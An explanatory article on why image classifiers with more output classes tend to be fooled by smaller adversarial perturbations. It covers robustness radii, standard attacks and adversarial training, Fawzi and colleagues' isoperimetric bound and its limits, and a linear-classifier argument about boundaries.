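# Why classifiers with more classes tend to be easier to fool with small perturbations

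## What it means for a classifier with many classes to be easy to fool

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and they label most ordinary images correctly. But with many of them, someone who knows the network can change the pixels of a correctly labeled image by amounts too small to see and get a wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such inputs to two groups that found them independently, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy.

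The smallest change that fools a classifier varies between classifiers, and it tends to shrink as the number of labels grows. It usually takes a smaller change to fool a classifier with a hundred labels than one with two or ten. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the number of labels is itself the cause or is only correlated with the cause.

### Regions, distances and budgets

An image with m pixel values is a point in m-dimensional space. A classifier with K classes divides that space into K decision regions, one per label, and the decision boundary is where two regions meet. Most networks compute a score for each class and choose the label with the highest score, so the top two scores are equal at a boundary.

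The robustness radius of an image is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, define it, up to notation, as

$$r(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x),$$

where f is the classifier, x the image and δ the change. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. An image that the classifier gets wrong has a radius too, and a large one only means that the classifier is stubbornly wrong about it.

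The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The two most common are the l2 and l-infinity norms. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary digital image stores 256 levels, so one step between levels is 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one would expect a classifier to ignore any change smaller than that step when the classes are well separated, but networks often fail to do so.

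For example, a classifier might label a two-pixel image "left" if the left pixel is brighter and "right" if the right one is. Its boundary is the line where the two pixels are equal. For the image x = (0.6, 0.3), the smallest change that reaches the boundary, in either norm, darkens the left pixel by 0.15 and brightens the right one by 0.15. The l-infinity radius is therefore 0.15, and the l2 radius is about 0.21. The two norms differ much more for real images. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03 in l-infinity and about 1.7 in l2.

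A perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, in a stated norm. The two-pixel image is safe with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 but not with one of 0.2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the public leaderboard for this kind of test, set budgets that most later work has kept: 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in l-infinity for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These budgets are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters what the picture shows.

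The ideal measure is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Experimenters instead report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacks they tried. This share is an upper bound on the ideal one, because an attack can fail even when a successful change exists.

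Certified accuracy can underestimate robust accuracy, because it counts only the images for which someone has proved that the label is correct and that no change within the budget alters it. One such proof uses the Lipschitz constant L of the scores, which is the most they can change per unit change of the input. For the l2 norm, Brau and colleagues give a guaranteed radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by √2 · L. In the toy case, the scores can be the two pixel values, so the gap is 0.3, L is 1, and the guaranteed radius is 0.21, which is also the true radius. If the analyst could prove only that L is at most 2, the guaranteed radius would drop to about 0.11. With an l2 budget of 0.15, the image would then count towards robust accuracy, because no attack within the budget can succeed, but not towards certified accuracy, because the proof covers only changes up to about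 0.11.

### The datasets

Most experiments on the number of classes use a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Classes (K) | Image size in pixels | Values per image | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | handwritten digits |
| SVHN | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | digits from house numbers |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | animals and vehicles |
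| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | animals, plants, objects, scenes |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | reduced ImageNet photographs |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | varies; often 224 × 224 or 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 at 299 × 299 | photographs of objects and animals |

The two CIFAR sets are the most useful pair to compare because they have the same image size and total number of images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, with 6,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 also has 60,000, but 600 per class. Each CIFAR-100 image has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for its group, which is one of 20 groups of five classes (*CIFAR 100*). Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*). Image size grows with K down the table, which is one reason a comparison between MNIST and ImageNet can't isolate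 the effect of K.

### Attacks, and training against them

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label chosen beforehand. With K classes, an untargeted attack can therefore succeed with any of K − 1 labels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats the untargeted attack as a shortcut for trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original input.

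Carlini and Wagner's measurements show how much the choice of target label can matter. On MNIST, reaching a randomly chosen wrong label required an average l2 change of 1.76, about 30% more than the 1.36 required for the easiest wrong label. On ImageNet, the random target required three times as much change as the easiest (0.96 against 0.32). ImageNet's thousand classes may contribute to this larger gap, since a long list is more likely to contain some label close by. But the number of classes doesn't explain all the variation between datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, like MNIST, yet its random target required nearly twice as much change as the easiest (0.33 against 0.17). Part of that gap comes from the network's 20% error rate, since an image that is already misclassified needs no change to get a wrong label. Targeted attacks can still be easy in absolute terms. On ImageNet, Carlini and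 Wagner could push an image to any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

Four attacks come up often. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, finds the direction of change in each pixel value that raises the network's loss (its training penalty for wrong answers), then moves every value by the full budget in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label by minimising the size of the change plus a penalty that vanishes once the network outputs that label. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which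 runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for minimal changes, and one uses only the network's outputs. Two of the four attacks target nine wrong labels each, which is every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but fewer than one in a hundred on ImageNet.

The choice of attack can change the result substantially. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 and measured an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a newer ImageNet classifier that scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, with the same budget and images. The choice of attack also affects measured radii.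 *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) ranks attacks by how close they come to the smallest successful change that any of them found, and an attack that ranks badly will make radii look bigger than they are.

That CIFAR-10 network owed its robustness to adversarial training, the most widely used defence. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within the budget:

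$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the trainer runs an attack on each batch of images and then updates the network on the attacked versions. The attack has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% on MNIST, but Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way had no robustness to PGD, a stronger attack, when the perturbation budget was large.

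Training on PGD examples works better, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). The CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Some small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same label after adversarial training. Both effects matter for K, because a task with more classes may strain the network even without an attack. Performance has improved a lot since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench catalogue has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

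### Two ways to get more classes

One way to raise K is to add new categories along with new data, for example by extending a classifier of the digits 0 to 4 to cover 5 to 9 as well. This also changes the amount of training data. If each new digit adds its own training images, the total grows, and if the total stays fixed, each class gets fewer. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained nine MNIST classifiers on different numbers of digits and, in one version, held the total at 10,000 images, which gave each class 5,000 images with two digits and 1,000 with all ten. The test set changes too, since it now includes images of the added digits.

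The other way to add classes is to split existing categories more finely without changing the images. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris et al., 2020) illustrates this with pictures of dogs, cats and airplanes. A coarse classifier learns to label them "dog" or "not dog", while a fine one learns "dog", "cat" and "airplane" from the same pictures. CIFAR-100 has two sets of labels, so it allows the same comparison on a larger scale.

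If a new boundary splits an existing region and everything else stays in place, some images end up closer to their nearest boundary and none end up further away. Part of any loss of robustness therefore comes from counting more changes as errors. For example, a perturbation that changes the prediction from cat to airplane is an error for the fine classifier but not for the coarse one, which puts both in the same class. Qian and colleagues remove this part by counting an attack as successful only if it moves a picture into or out of "dog". Any remaining difference must come from training, because a network that learns from finer labels may put the dog boundary itself somewhere else, which in principle could help robustness as easily as hurt it.

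### Three measures that can disagree

"Easier to fool" can refer to at least three quantities.

The median radius is the size of change that is enough to fool the classifier on half of the images. Using it doesn't require choosing a budget, but it can miss changes in the tails. A classifier could become easier to fool on its most fragile quarter of images while the median stayed the same. Fawzi and colleagues plot their theoretical limit for the median but report their experiments at the 25th percentile, the change that is enough for that most fragile quarter. The results also depend on how misclassified images are counted. Under the definition above, a misclassified image has a positive radius. If the radius is instead the smallest change that leaves the image with a wrong label, a misclassified image has a radius of zero. A classifier with more classes usually makes more mistakes, so more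 of its images would have a radius of zero under this second definition.

Robust accuracy falls both when the classifier mislabels unperturbed images and when an attack flips correct labels. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy separates the two by giving the fraction of images the classifier first labelled correctly that it still labels correctly under attack.

Averages from Bunzel show how much the apparent effect of more classes can depend on the measure used. Across the RobustBench models at a budget of 8/255, mean clean accuracy is 87.49% on CIFAR-10 and 66.61% on CIFAR-100, and mean robust accuracy is 53.44% and 32.12%. Robust accuracy is therefore 21 points lower with a hundred classes. Among images that the models classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly afterward is 13 points lower, at about 48% compared with 61%. But the attack reduces accuracy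 by almost the same amount on both datasets, 34.1 and 34.5 points, so someone who looked only at this drop would conclude that having ten times as many classes made no difference. The two averages cover different sets of models, so they can't show whether the number of classes caused any of these differences. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* recommends tuning the classifiers to similar clean accuracy before comparing their drops, which would avoid this problem but is hard to do when one task is much harder than the other.

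### Three explanations

Fawzi and colleagues attribute the effect to the data. If the images are generated by a smooth function of random noise, every classifier's robustness has an upper limit, which falls slowly as the number of classes, K, grows. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) attributes the effect to the decision boundary, which becomes more complicated with every added class, leaving the typical image with more boundaries nearby. A rival view is that the number of classes matters less than which classes they are, how closely they resemble one another, and how hard they are to learn robustly. Its supporters can cite *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021), which found gaps of up to 40 to 50 points between the most and least robust classes of a single CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classifier, where K is the same for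 every class.

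## The case that any classifier loses robustness as classes are added

Fawzi and colleagues prove their limit on robustness without assuming anything about how the classifier works, so it applies to a neural network, a lookup table or a person. Under their assumption about the data, some share of the images must lie close to a decision boundary no matter where the boundaries are, and that share grows with the number of classes.

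### The assumption about the data

The assumption is that a generative model g produces the images. The model takes a random vector z with d entries, each drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, and turns it into the image g(z). The space of these vectors is called the latent space. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a common kind of image generator in 2018, work this way. The latent dimension d is usually much smaller than the number of pixel values. The GANs in the paper's experiments have d = 100 and produce images with thousands of pixel values.

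The generator also has to be smooth, meaning that nearby vectors give nearby images. Fawzi and colleagues express this with a function ω, the modulus of continuity, which caps the distance between two images given the distance between their vectors:

$$\|g(z)-g(z')\| \le \omega\big(\|z-z'\|_2\big) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g, so moving z by one unit changes the image by at most L. The norm on the left can be any norm, so the theorem covers both l2 and l-infinity changes, though ω will differ between them. The value ω(0) may be above zero, which lets g jump and so allows gaps between classes.

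The paper defends its smoothness assumption with a standard check on image generators, which tests whether the images change gradually along a straight line through the latent space. Generators that pass are at least roughly smooth, but this doesn't show that real photographs come from a similar process.

### Changes that stay inside the data and changes that leave it

An attacker who is free to alter any pixel will usually end up with an image that g could never produce. Fawzi and colleagues therefore work with two radii. The unconstrained radius r_unc(x) is the ordinary robustness radius, which allows any change. The in-distribution radius allows only changes that lead to another image from g. For x = g(z), it is

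$$r_{\text{in}}(x) = \min_{r} \|g(z+r)-x\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(x).$$

The free attacker can also make any in-distribution change, so r_unc(x) ≤ r_in(x), and any upper limit on r_in(x) is also an upper limit on r_unc(x). The paper's Theorem 2 shows that no upper limit on r_unc(x) that holds for all classifiers can be less than half the limit on r_in(x).

The proof starts with any classifier f and builds a modified one, f̃, which gives each input the label that f gives to the nearest image g can produce. The two classifiers agree on generated images, so f̃ has the same accuracy and in-distribution radius as f. Let x = g(z) be a generated image, and let x′ be any altered version of x that f̃ labels differently. Let g(z*) be the generated image nearest to x′.

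No generated image is closer to x′ than g(z*) is. Since x is itself a generated image, g(z*) is at most as far from x′ as x is. By the triangle inequality, g(z*) is therefore at most twice as far from x as x′ is. But g(z*) is a generated image with a different label from x, so its distance from x is at least r_in(x). Every successful x′ must therefore lie at least r_in(x)/2 from x, so the unconstrained radius of f̃ is at least half its in-distribution radius.

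### The proof of the main theorem

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, and independently Christer Borell, proved in the 1970s. It concerns what happens to a set of latent vectors when one enlarges it by a distance s, that is, adds every point within s of the set. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(a) is the probability of a draw below a. If a set A has Gaussian probability Φ(a), the enlarged set A_s satisfies

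$$\nu(A_s) \ge \Phi(a+s),$$

where ν is Gaussian probability. Half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary, gain exactly this much, and no set of the same probability gains less.

The inequality doesn't depend on the dimension d. For any set that contains half of the probability, a = 0, so enlarging the set by 2 gives a set with probability at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. In 100 dimensions a typical vector has length about 10, so a step one fifth that long is enough to reach the original set from nearly everywhere in the space.

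Theorem 1 applies this to a classifier f and an image distance η.

1. Pull the classes back to the latent space. Let B_i be the set of vectors whose images f labels i. These sets fill the latent space without overlapping, and the probability of B_i is p_i, the share of images that f labels i.
2. Enlarge the complement of each class. The vectors outside B_i have probability 1 − p_i; call this Φ(a_i). Enlarge that set by s = ω⁻¹(η). It now takes in a rim of B_i, made up of the class-i vectors that have a vector of some other class within distance s.
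3. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(a_i + s). Subtracting the probability of the original set leaves at least Φ(a_i + s) − Φ(a_i) for the rim.
4. Return to the images. If z is in the rim, some z′ within distance s has a different label, and smoothness guarantees that g(z) and g(z′) differ by at most ω(s) = η. The in-distribution radius of g(z) is therefore at most η.
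5. Add up the rims. Each lies inside its own class, so nothing is counted twice.

The result is

$$P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\Phi(a_i+s)-\Phi(a_i)\Big].$$

If the classifier assigns the same share of images to every class, this becomes

$$P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big) \;\ge\; K\big[\Phi(a+s)-\Phi(a)\big], \qquad a=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1K\right).$$

Increasing K reduces robustness because smaller classes have a larger share of their probability near the edge, even when each has the best possible shape. In the inequality, that shape is a half-space, which has the least probability near its edge of any set with the same total probability. With two equal classes, the half-space is everything beyond 0 on a bell curve, and half of its probability lies within 0.67 of the edge. With a thousand equal classes, it is everything beyond 3.09, where the curve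 drops so steeply that half of the probability lies within 0.20 of the edge.

Two classes can both be half-spaces, and the limit is exact if the smoothness condition also holds with equality. No classifier reaches the limit with three or more classes, because they can't all be half-spaces. In that case, *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture* (Milman and Neeman, 2018) identifies the partition with the least boundary.

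### The limit for 2 to 1,000 classes

To limit the median radius, set the right-hand side for equal classes to one half. This gives Φ(a + s) = 1 − 1/(2K), so

$$s_K = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2K}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac1K\right).$$

The table assumes ω(t) = t, so image distances are no larger than latent distances. The middle columns show the limit divided by the typical norm of an image, about √d here. The last column shows the smallest possible share of images with a radius of 0.1 or less.

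| Classes (K) | Median radius at most | As a share of the typical norm, d = 100 | As a share of the typical norm, d = 1,000 | Images with radius ≤ 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 6.7% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 29% |

Going from two classes to a thousand lowers the limit by a factor of 3.4. Because the typical norm grows as √d, an elevenfold rise in d lowers the relative limit by about the same factor. In the table, two classes with d = 1,000 have nearly the same relative limit as a thousand classes with d = 100.

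Most of the drop in the limit also happens while K is small. The limit falls from 0.67 with 2 classes to 0.36 with 10, but only to 0.20 with 1,000. For large K it shrinks roughly as 1/√(log K). Halving the limit for 1,000 classes would take either about a hundred billion classes or a fourfold increase in d.

These figures assume classes of equal size. If one of ten classes takes half of the images and the other nine share the rest, the limit on the median is 0.46, about two thirds of the way down from the two-class figure to the ten-class one. The limit depends on how often the classifier assigns each label, whether or not the labels are correct, so a label it almost never assigns hardly changes the limit. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no boundary, and the theorem puts no limit on it.

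The paper contrasts this dependence on K with earlier work by one of its authors, Alhussein Fawzi. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest adversarial change with the smallest change that works when the attacker may only move within a randomly chosen subspace. For a linear classifier with K classes, their result holds with probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, where a smaller δ makes the result less precise. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 78% for ten classes and negative for a hundred. Adding classes therefore weakened the guarantee that an attack would succeed. This does not show that attacks fail more often, so the two results don't conflict.

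### What dimension and smoothness contribute

If g has Lipschitz constant L, every distance in the table's second column gets multiplied by L. The limit on the median radius, relative to the typical image norm, is

$$\frac{s_K\,L}{\mathbb{E}\|g(z)\|}.$$

Fawzi and colleagues rescale the images so that the denominator equals the average length of z, about √d. The limit is then proportional to L/√d, so it is low when the generator is smooth and has a high-dimensional latent space. A generator with twice the Lipschitz constant needs four times the latent dimension to give the same limit.

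This makes d look like a quantity one could vary while L stays fixed, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Fawzi and colleagues, doubted that this was legitimate. The reviewer gave the example of enlarging the generated images, which increases both the number of pixel values and L. By the formula above, the added pixel values do not change the relative limit. Copying each pixel into a two-by-two block doubles all l2 distances between images, so L and the typical norm both double and the relative limit stays the same.

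A larger d tightens the limit only if the extra latent dimensions add variation to the images without making g more sensitive to z. For example, adding a thousand entries to z that don't affect g's output would leave the images, L and the limit unchanged.

Experiments on image size therefore can't directly test the theorem's prediction about d. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the same pictures at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and found that attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel at larger sizes. But nobody knows whether a generator would need more latent dimensions to produce the larger pictures.

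Their results bear more directly on a related theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), which gives a limit for images spread over a cube of possible pixel values, with no generator involved, as long as no class packs its images too densely. K matters only through the condition that the class's region fill less than half of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixel values rises. At densities that high, the theorem's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images falls below zero, so it guarantees nothing, yet the attacks still got easier.

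The smoothness assumption can fail in a similar way. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, used the same isoperimetric inequality to find how large L has to be if the data form separate groups. For two equal Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres D apart, they proved

$$L \ge \sigma\, e^{D^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

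If the centres are six standard deviations apart, L must be at least 90σ. The two-class limit on the median radius is then no lower than 0.67 × 90σ, or about 60σ, which is ten times the distance between the clusters.

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem covers any way of labelling images, including a person's. So if small changes don't fool people, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. They see no contradiction at d = 100 latent dimensions, where the limits are still fairly loose, but warn that one could appear if researchers used many more dimensions to model more complex data.

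### The simplified formulas

The sum in Theorem 1 is easy to compute but hides how the limit depends on K, so the paper also gives simpler versions. If no class takes more than half of the images, then

$$P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-s^2/2}.$$

At η = 2L, or s = 2, this guarantees that at least 83% of images have a radius of 2L or less. The unsimplified sum gives 95% for two equal classes and 99% for ten.

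A second version, equation (4) in the paper, brings in K explicitly. For at least five equal classes it should read

$$P\big(r_{\text{in}}(x)\le\eta\big) \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-s^2/2}\;e^{-s\sqrt{\log\left(K^2/(4\pi\log K)\right)}}, \qquad s=\omega^{-1}(\eta).$$

The square root is a lower bound on a, the point on the bell curve where each class begins. The formula requires K ≥ 5 because with four or fewer classes the outer logarithm is negative and the root isn't a real number.

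Both the preprint and the published conference text (Fawzi and colleagues) have η instead of s in the last exponent of the equation, although the proof uses s. The two are equal when ω(t) = t, but the printed version can't be right in general. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 changes only the units. It multiplies both η and L by 255, so s = η/L stays the same, as it should. With η in the exponent, the last factor would shrink almost to zero, and nearly every image would count as vulnerable.

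The paper makes another slip by stating the lemma behind equation (4) only for distances of at least 1. The medians are all below 1, so this condition would rule out using the equation for them. But the proof never uses the condition and works for any positive distance.

Theorem 4 limits the average radius instead of the median, and allows g to be only an approximation of the real source of images. Let δ be the 1-Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, which is the average distance between the two when one pairs them up as closely as possible. For a concave ω, and at least five equal classes, the average unconstrained radius satisfies

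$$\mathbb{E}\,r_{\text{unc}}(x) \;\le\; \omega\!\left(\frac{\log(4\pi\log K)}{\sqrt{2\log K}}\right)+\delta.$$

The proof first bounds the average latent distance to a boundary. For each distance, it takes the largest possible share of vectors that lie farther than that distance from a boundary, then adds up these shares over all distances. It then pairs each real image with a generated one. If the classifier gives the two images different labels, moving from the real image to the generated one is enough to change the label. If it gives them the same label, the attacker moves to the generated image and then to the nearest boundary. The first move has an average length of δ, and the average length of the second is at most the limit for generated images.

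The formula goes to zero as K grows if δ is zero and ω falls continuously to zero at zero distance. But it is very loose at realistic values of K, much looser than equation (4). The table compares both formulas with their unsimplified versions, again for ω(t) = t and δ = 0.

| Classes (K) | Median, from the sum | Median, from equation (4) | Average, unsimplified | Average, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
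| 10 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

The unsimplified limit on the average, with equal classes, is Kφ(a) − a, where φ is the height of the bell curve. At K = 10 this is 0.47. Replacing a with its lower estimate raises it to 1.03, and dropping a term from a denominator raises it to 1.57, the value the simplified formula gives. The unsimplified limit for two classes is 0.80, and the simplified formula doesn't fall below that until K reaches about 300 billion. The simplified formula therefore shows the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size.

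Theorem 3, the remaining result, concerns two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of images (a different δ from the one above). If each class of the first takes up at most ½ − δ of the images, then for at least

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-s^2/2}-2\delta$$

of the images, a single change of size at most η alters the labels of both. This offers an explanation for transferable attacks, which an attacker designs against one network and uses successfully on another. The number of classes doesn't appear in this formula.

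### Images that fall between classes

The same reviewer objected, more fundamentally, that the theorem includes images no one should expect a classifier to handle. Suppose g generates faces and the task is to name the person. A vector halfway between those of two real people is quite likely under the Gaussian distribution, and it produces a face that belongs to neither. A small change will switch the label between the two people because the face is ambiguous, and a human would have the same trouble. The reviewer concluded that the result might have little to do with why neural networks fail on clear photographs.

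Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) give this objection some mathematical support in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, although they study the quality of generated images. They consider a smooth generator that must cover m separate groups of images equally often. Because the generator can't jump from one group to the next, vectors near a border in the latent space produce images that belong to no group. The share of such vectors is at least the total probability of the rims around the m regions, which is the same sum that appears in Theorem 1. They show that it can grow in proportion to √(log m) when the latent space has at least m − 1 dimensions. So in their setting, the theorem's dependence on K comes from the vectors that produce bad images.

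The dependence on K can disappear if each class has its own generator. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the isoperimetric inequality to the mistakes within each class instead of the borders between classes. The resulting limit on accuracy under attack depends on the error rate and on the perturbation budget divided by L. For example, if a classifier mislabels at least 5% of each class and the budget equals L, its accuracy under attack can't exceed about 74%, whether there are ten classes or a thousand. More classes would lower this limit only indirectly, by making the classifier less accurate or the generators smoother.

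### What a falling limit implies for a particular classifier

Fawzi and colleagues write that their limit's dependence on the number of classes, K, confirms earlier observations that robustness decreases as K grows. That claim goes further than Theorem 1, which limits the robustness of the best possible classifier for each K. An actual classifier can be far below the limit, as all of the paper's classifiers for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are. Those experiments also couldn't have shown an effect of K, because both datasets have ten classes. Another reviewer asked Fawzi and colleagues whether a large number of classes greatly lowered the limit on any real dataset.

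A classifier must lose robustness as classes are added only if it starts close enough to the limit. If ω(t) = t, a ten-class classifier whose median radius is 0.30 is below the ten-class limit of 0.36 but above the hundred-class limit of 0.25, so extending it to a hundred equal classes must make it less robust. If its median radius were 0.10, the theorem wouldn't require any loss until K reached about a hundred billion.

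A classifier with many classes can also be more robust than one with two. The paper's appendix describes a two-class classifier that divides the latent space like a chessboard, with cells of side 1 and alternating labels. With d = 100, a vector is close to a boundary if any one of its hundred entries is close to a whole number, and the paper's formula gives a median radius of 0.007 or less. Another classifier uses only the signs of the first ten entries of z and gives each combination a different label. It has 1,024 equal classes and a median radius of 0.084, which is less than half of the limit for that number of classes but at least twelve times the radius of the two-class chessboard.

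## The case that each new class adds a boundary near the data

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem assumes a smooth generator, but a simpler argument uses only the classifier's scores. With K classes, an image has up to K − 1 boundaries around it, one for each rival label, and its robustness radius is the distance to the nearest one. Adding a class adds a rival, so if the existing classes' scores stay the same, the nearest boundary can get closer but not further away.

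### The nearest of K − 1 boundaries

The argument is exact for a linear classifier, which gives class k the score f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k. Here w_k is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and b_k is a constant. Take an image with label y and a rival k. A change δ narrows the gap between their scores by (w_k − w_y) · δ. For a change of a given length, this is largest when δ points in the direction of w_k − w_y, and it then equals the length of δ times ‖w_y − w_k‖. So the rival catches up after a distance of (f_y − f_k)/‖w_y − w_k‖. The label changes as soon as any one rival catches up, which gives

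$$r(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}.$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this formula and a version for other norms. For l-infinity changes, the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the scores are the pixel values, the denominators are √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity, and the formula gives the same radii as before.

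Neural networks aren't linear, but the formula is still useful close to an image. The DeepFool attack replaces the network's scores with linear approximations, moves to the nearest boundary the formula predicts, and repeats this from the new point until the label changes. The method is greedy, so it may miss the smallest change. Still, Fawzi and colleagues found in 2016 that the boundaries of three networks looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices around random test images, except at the junctions where the boundaries of two different rival classes meet.

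The minimum of more distances tends to be smaller, just as the shortest person in a group of a hundred is usually shorter than the shortest in a group of ten. Suppose there is a 1% chance that any given rival's boundary lies within the perturbation budget, independently of the others. The chance that at least one boundary does is then 9% with ten classes and 63% with a hundred.

Real rivals aren't independent. Similar classes tend to lie in similar directions from an image, so once a classifier has one breed of dog, adding a second may make a picture of a cat only slightly easier to misclassify. Some rivals never matter, because another class always outscores y before they do. The calculation also assumes that new classes are as close as the old ones, but adding a hundred distant classes doesn't change the minimum distance.

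### Adding, splitting and merging labels

Suppose a classifier picks the highest of K scores, and someone adds a class with its own score while leaving the other K scores unchanged. The score for a label y must now exceed one more score for an image to be labeled y, so the new decision region of y lies inside the old one. If an image keeps the label y, any perturbation that took it out of the old region also takes it out of the new one. Its radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label, therefore shrinks or stays the same. This argument needs no assumption about distances and holds for any norm and any scores, linear or not.

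Merging labels has the opposite effect. Let f be a classifier with fine labels and let h be a rule that merges some of them, for example by turning every breed of dog into "dog". A change that alters the merged label must also have altered the fine one, so

$$r_{h\circ f}(x)\;\ge\;r_f(x)\quad\text{for every image } x.$$

Read backwards, the same inequality covers splitting a label, which leaves the radii in the other classes exactly as they were.

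The condition that the image keeps its label matters because an image whose label changes can end up farther from the nearest boundary. If the two-pixel classifier gets a third label, "dark", with a constant score of 0.5, that label wins whenever both pixels are below 0.5. The image (0.6, 0.3) is still "left", but its distance to the nearest boundary falls from 0.21 to 0.10. The image (0.40, 0.39) used to be "left" with a radius of only 0.007, because its two pixels are almost equal. It is now "dark", with a radius of 0.10. If most of the images were like this second one, adding the class would raise the average radius.

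The argument also fails when the model is retrained, because retraining moves the old boundaries. Training sets all the weights together, so going from ten classes to a hundred changes the weights for the original ten, which changes both the gaps and the denominators in the formula. Only experiments with retrained models can show whether this usually helps or hurts robustness.

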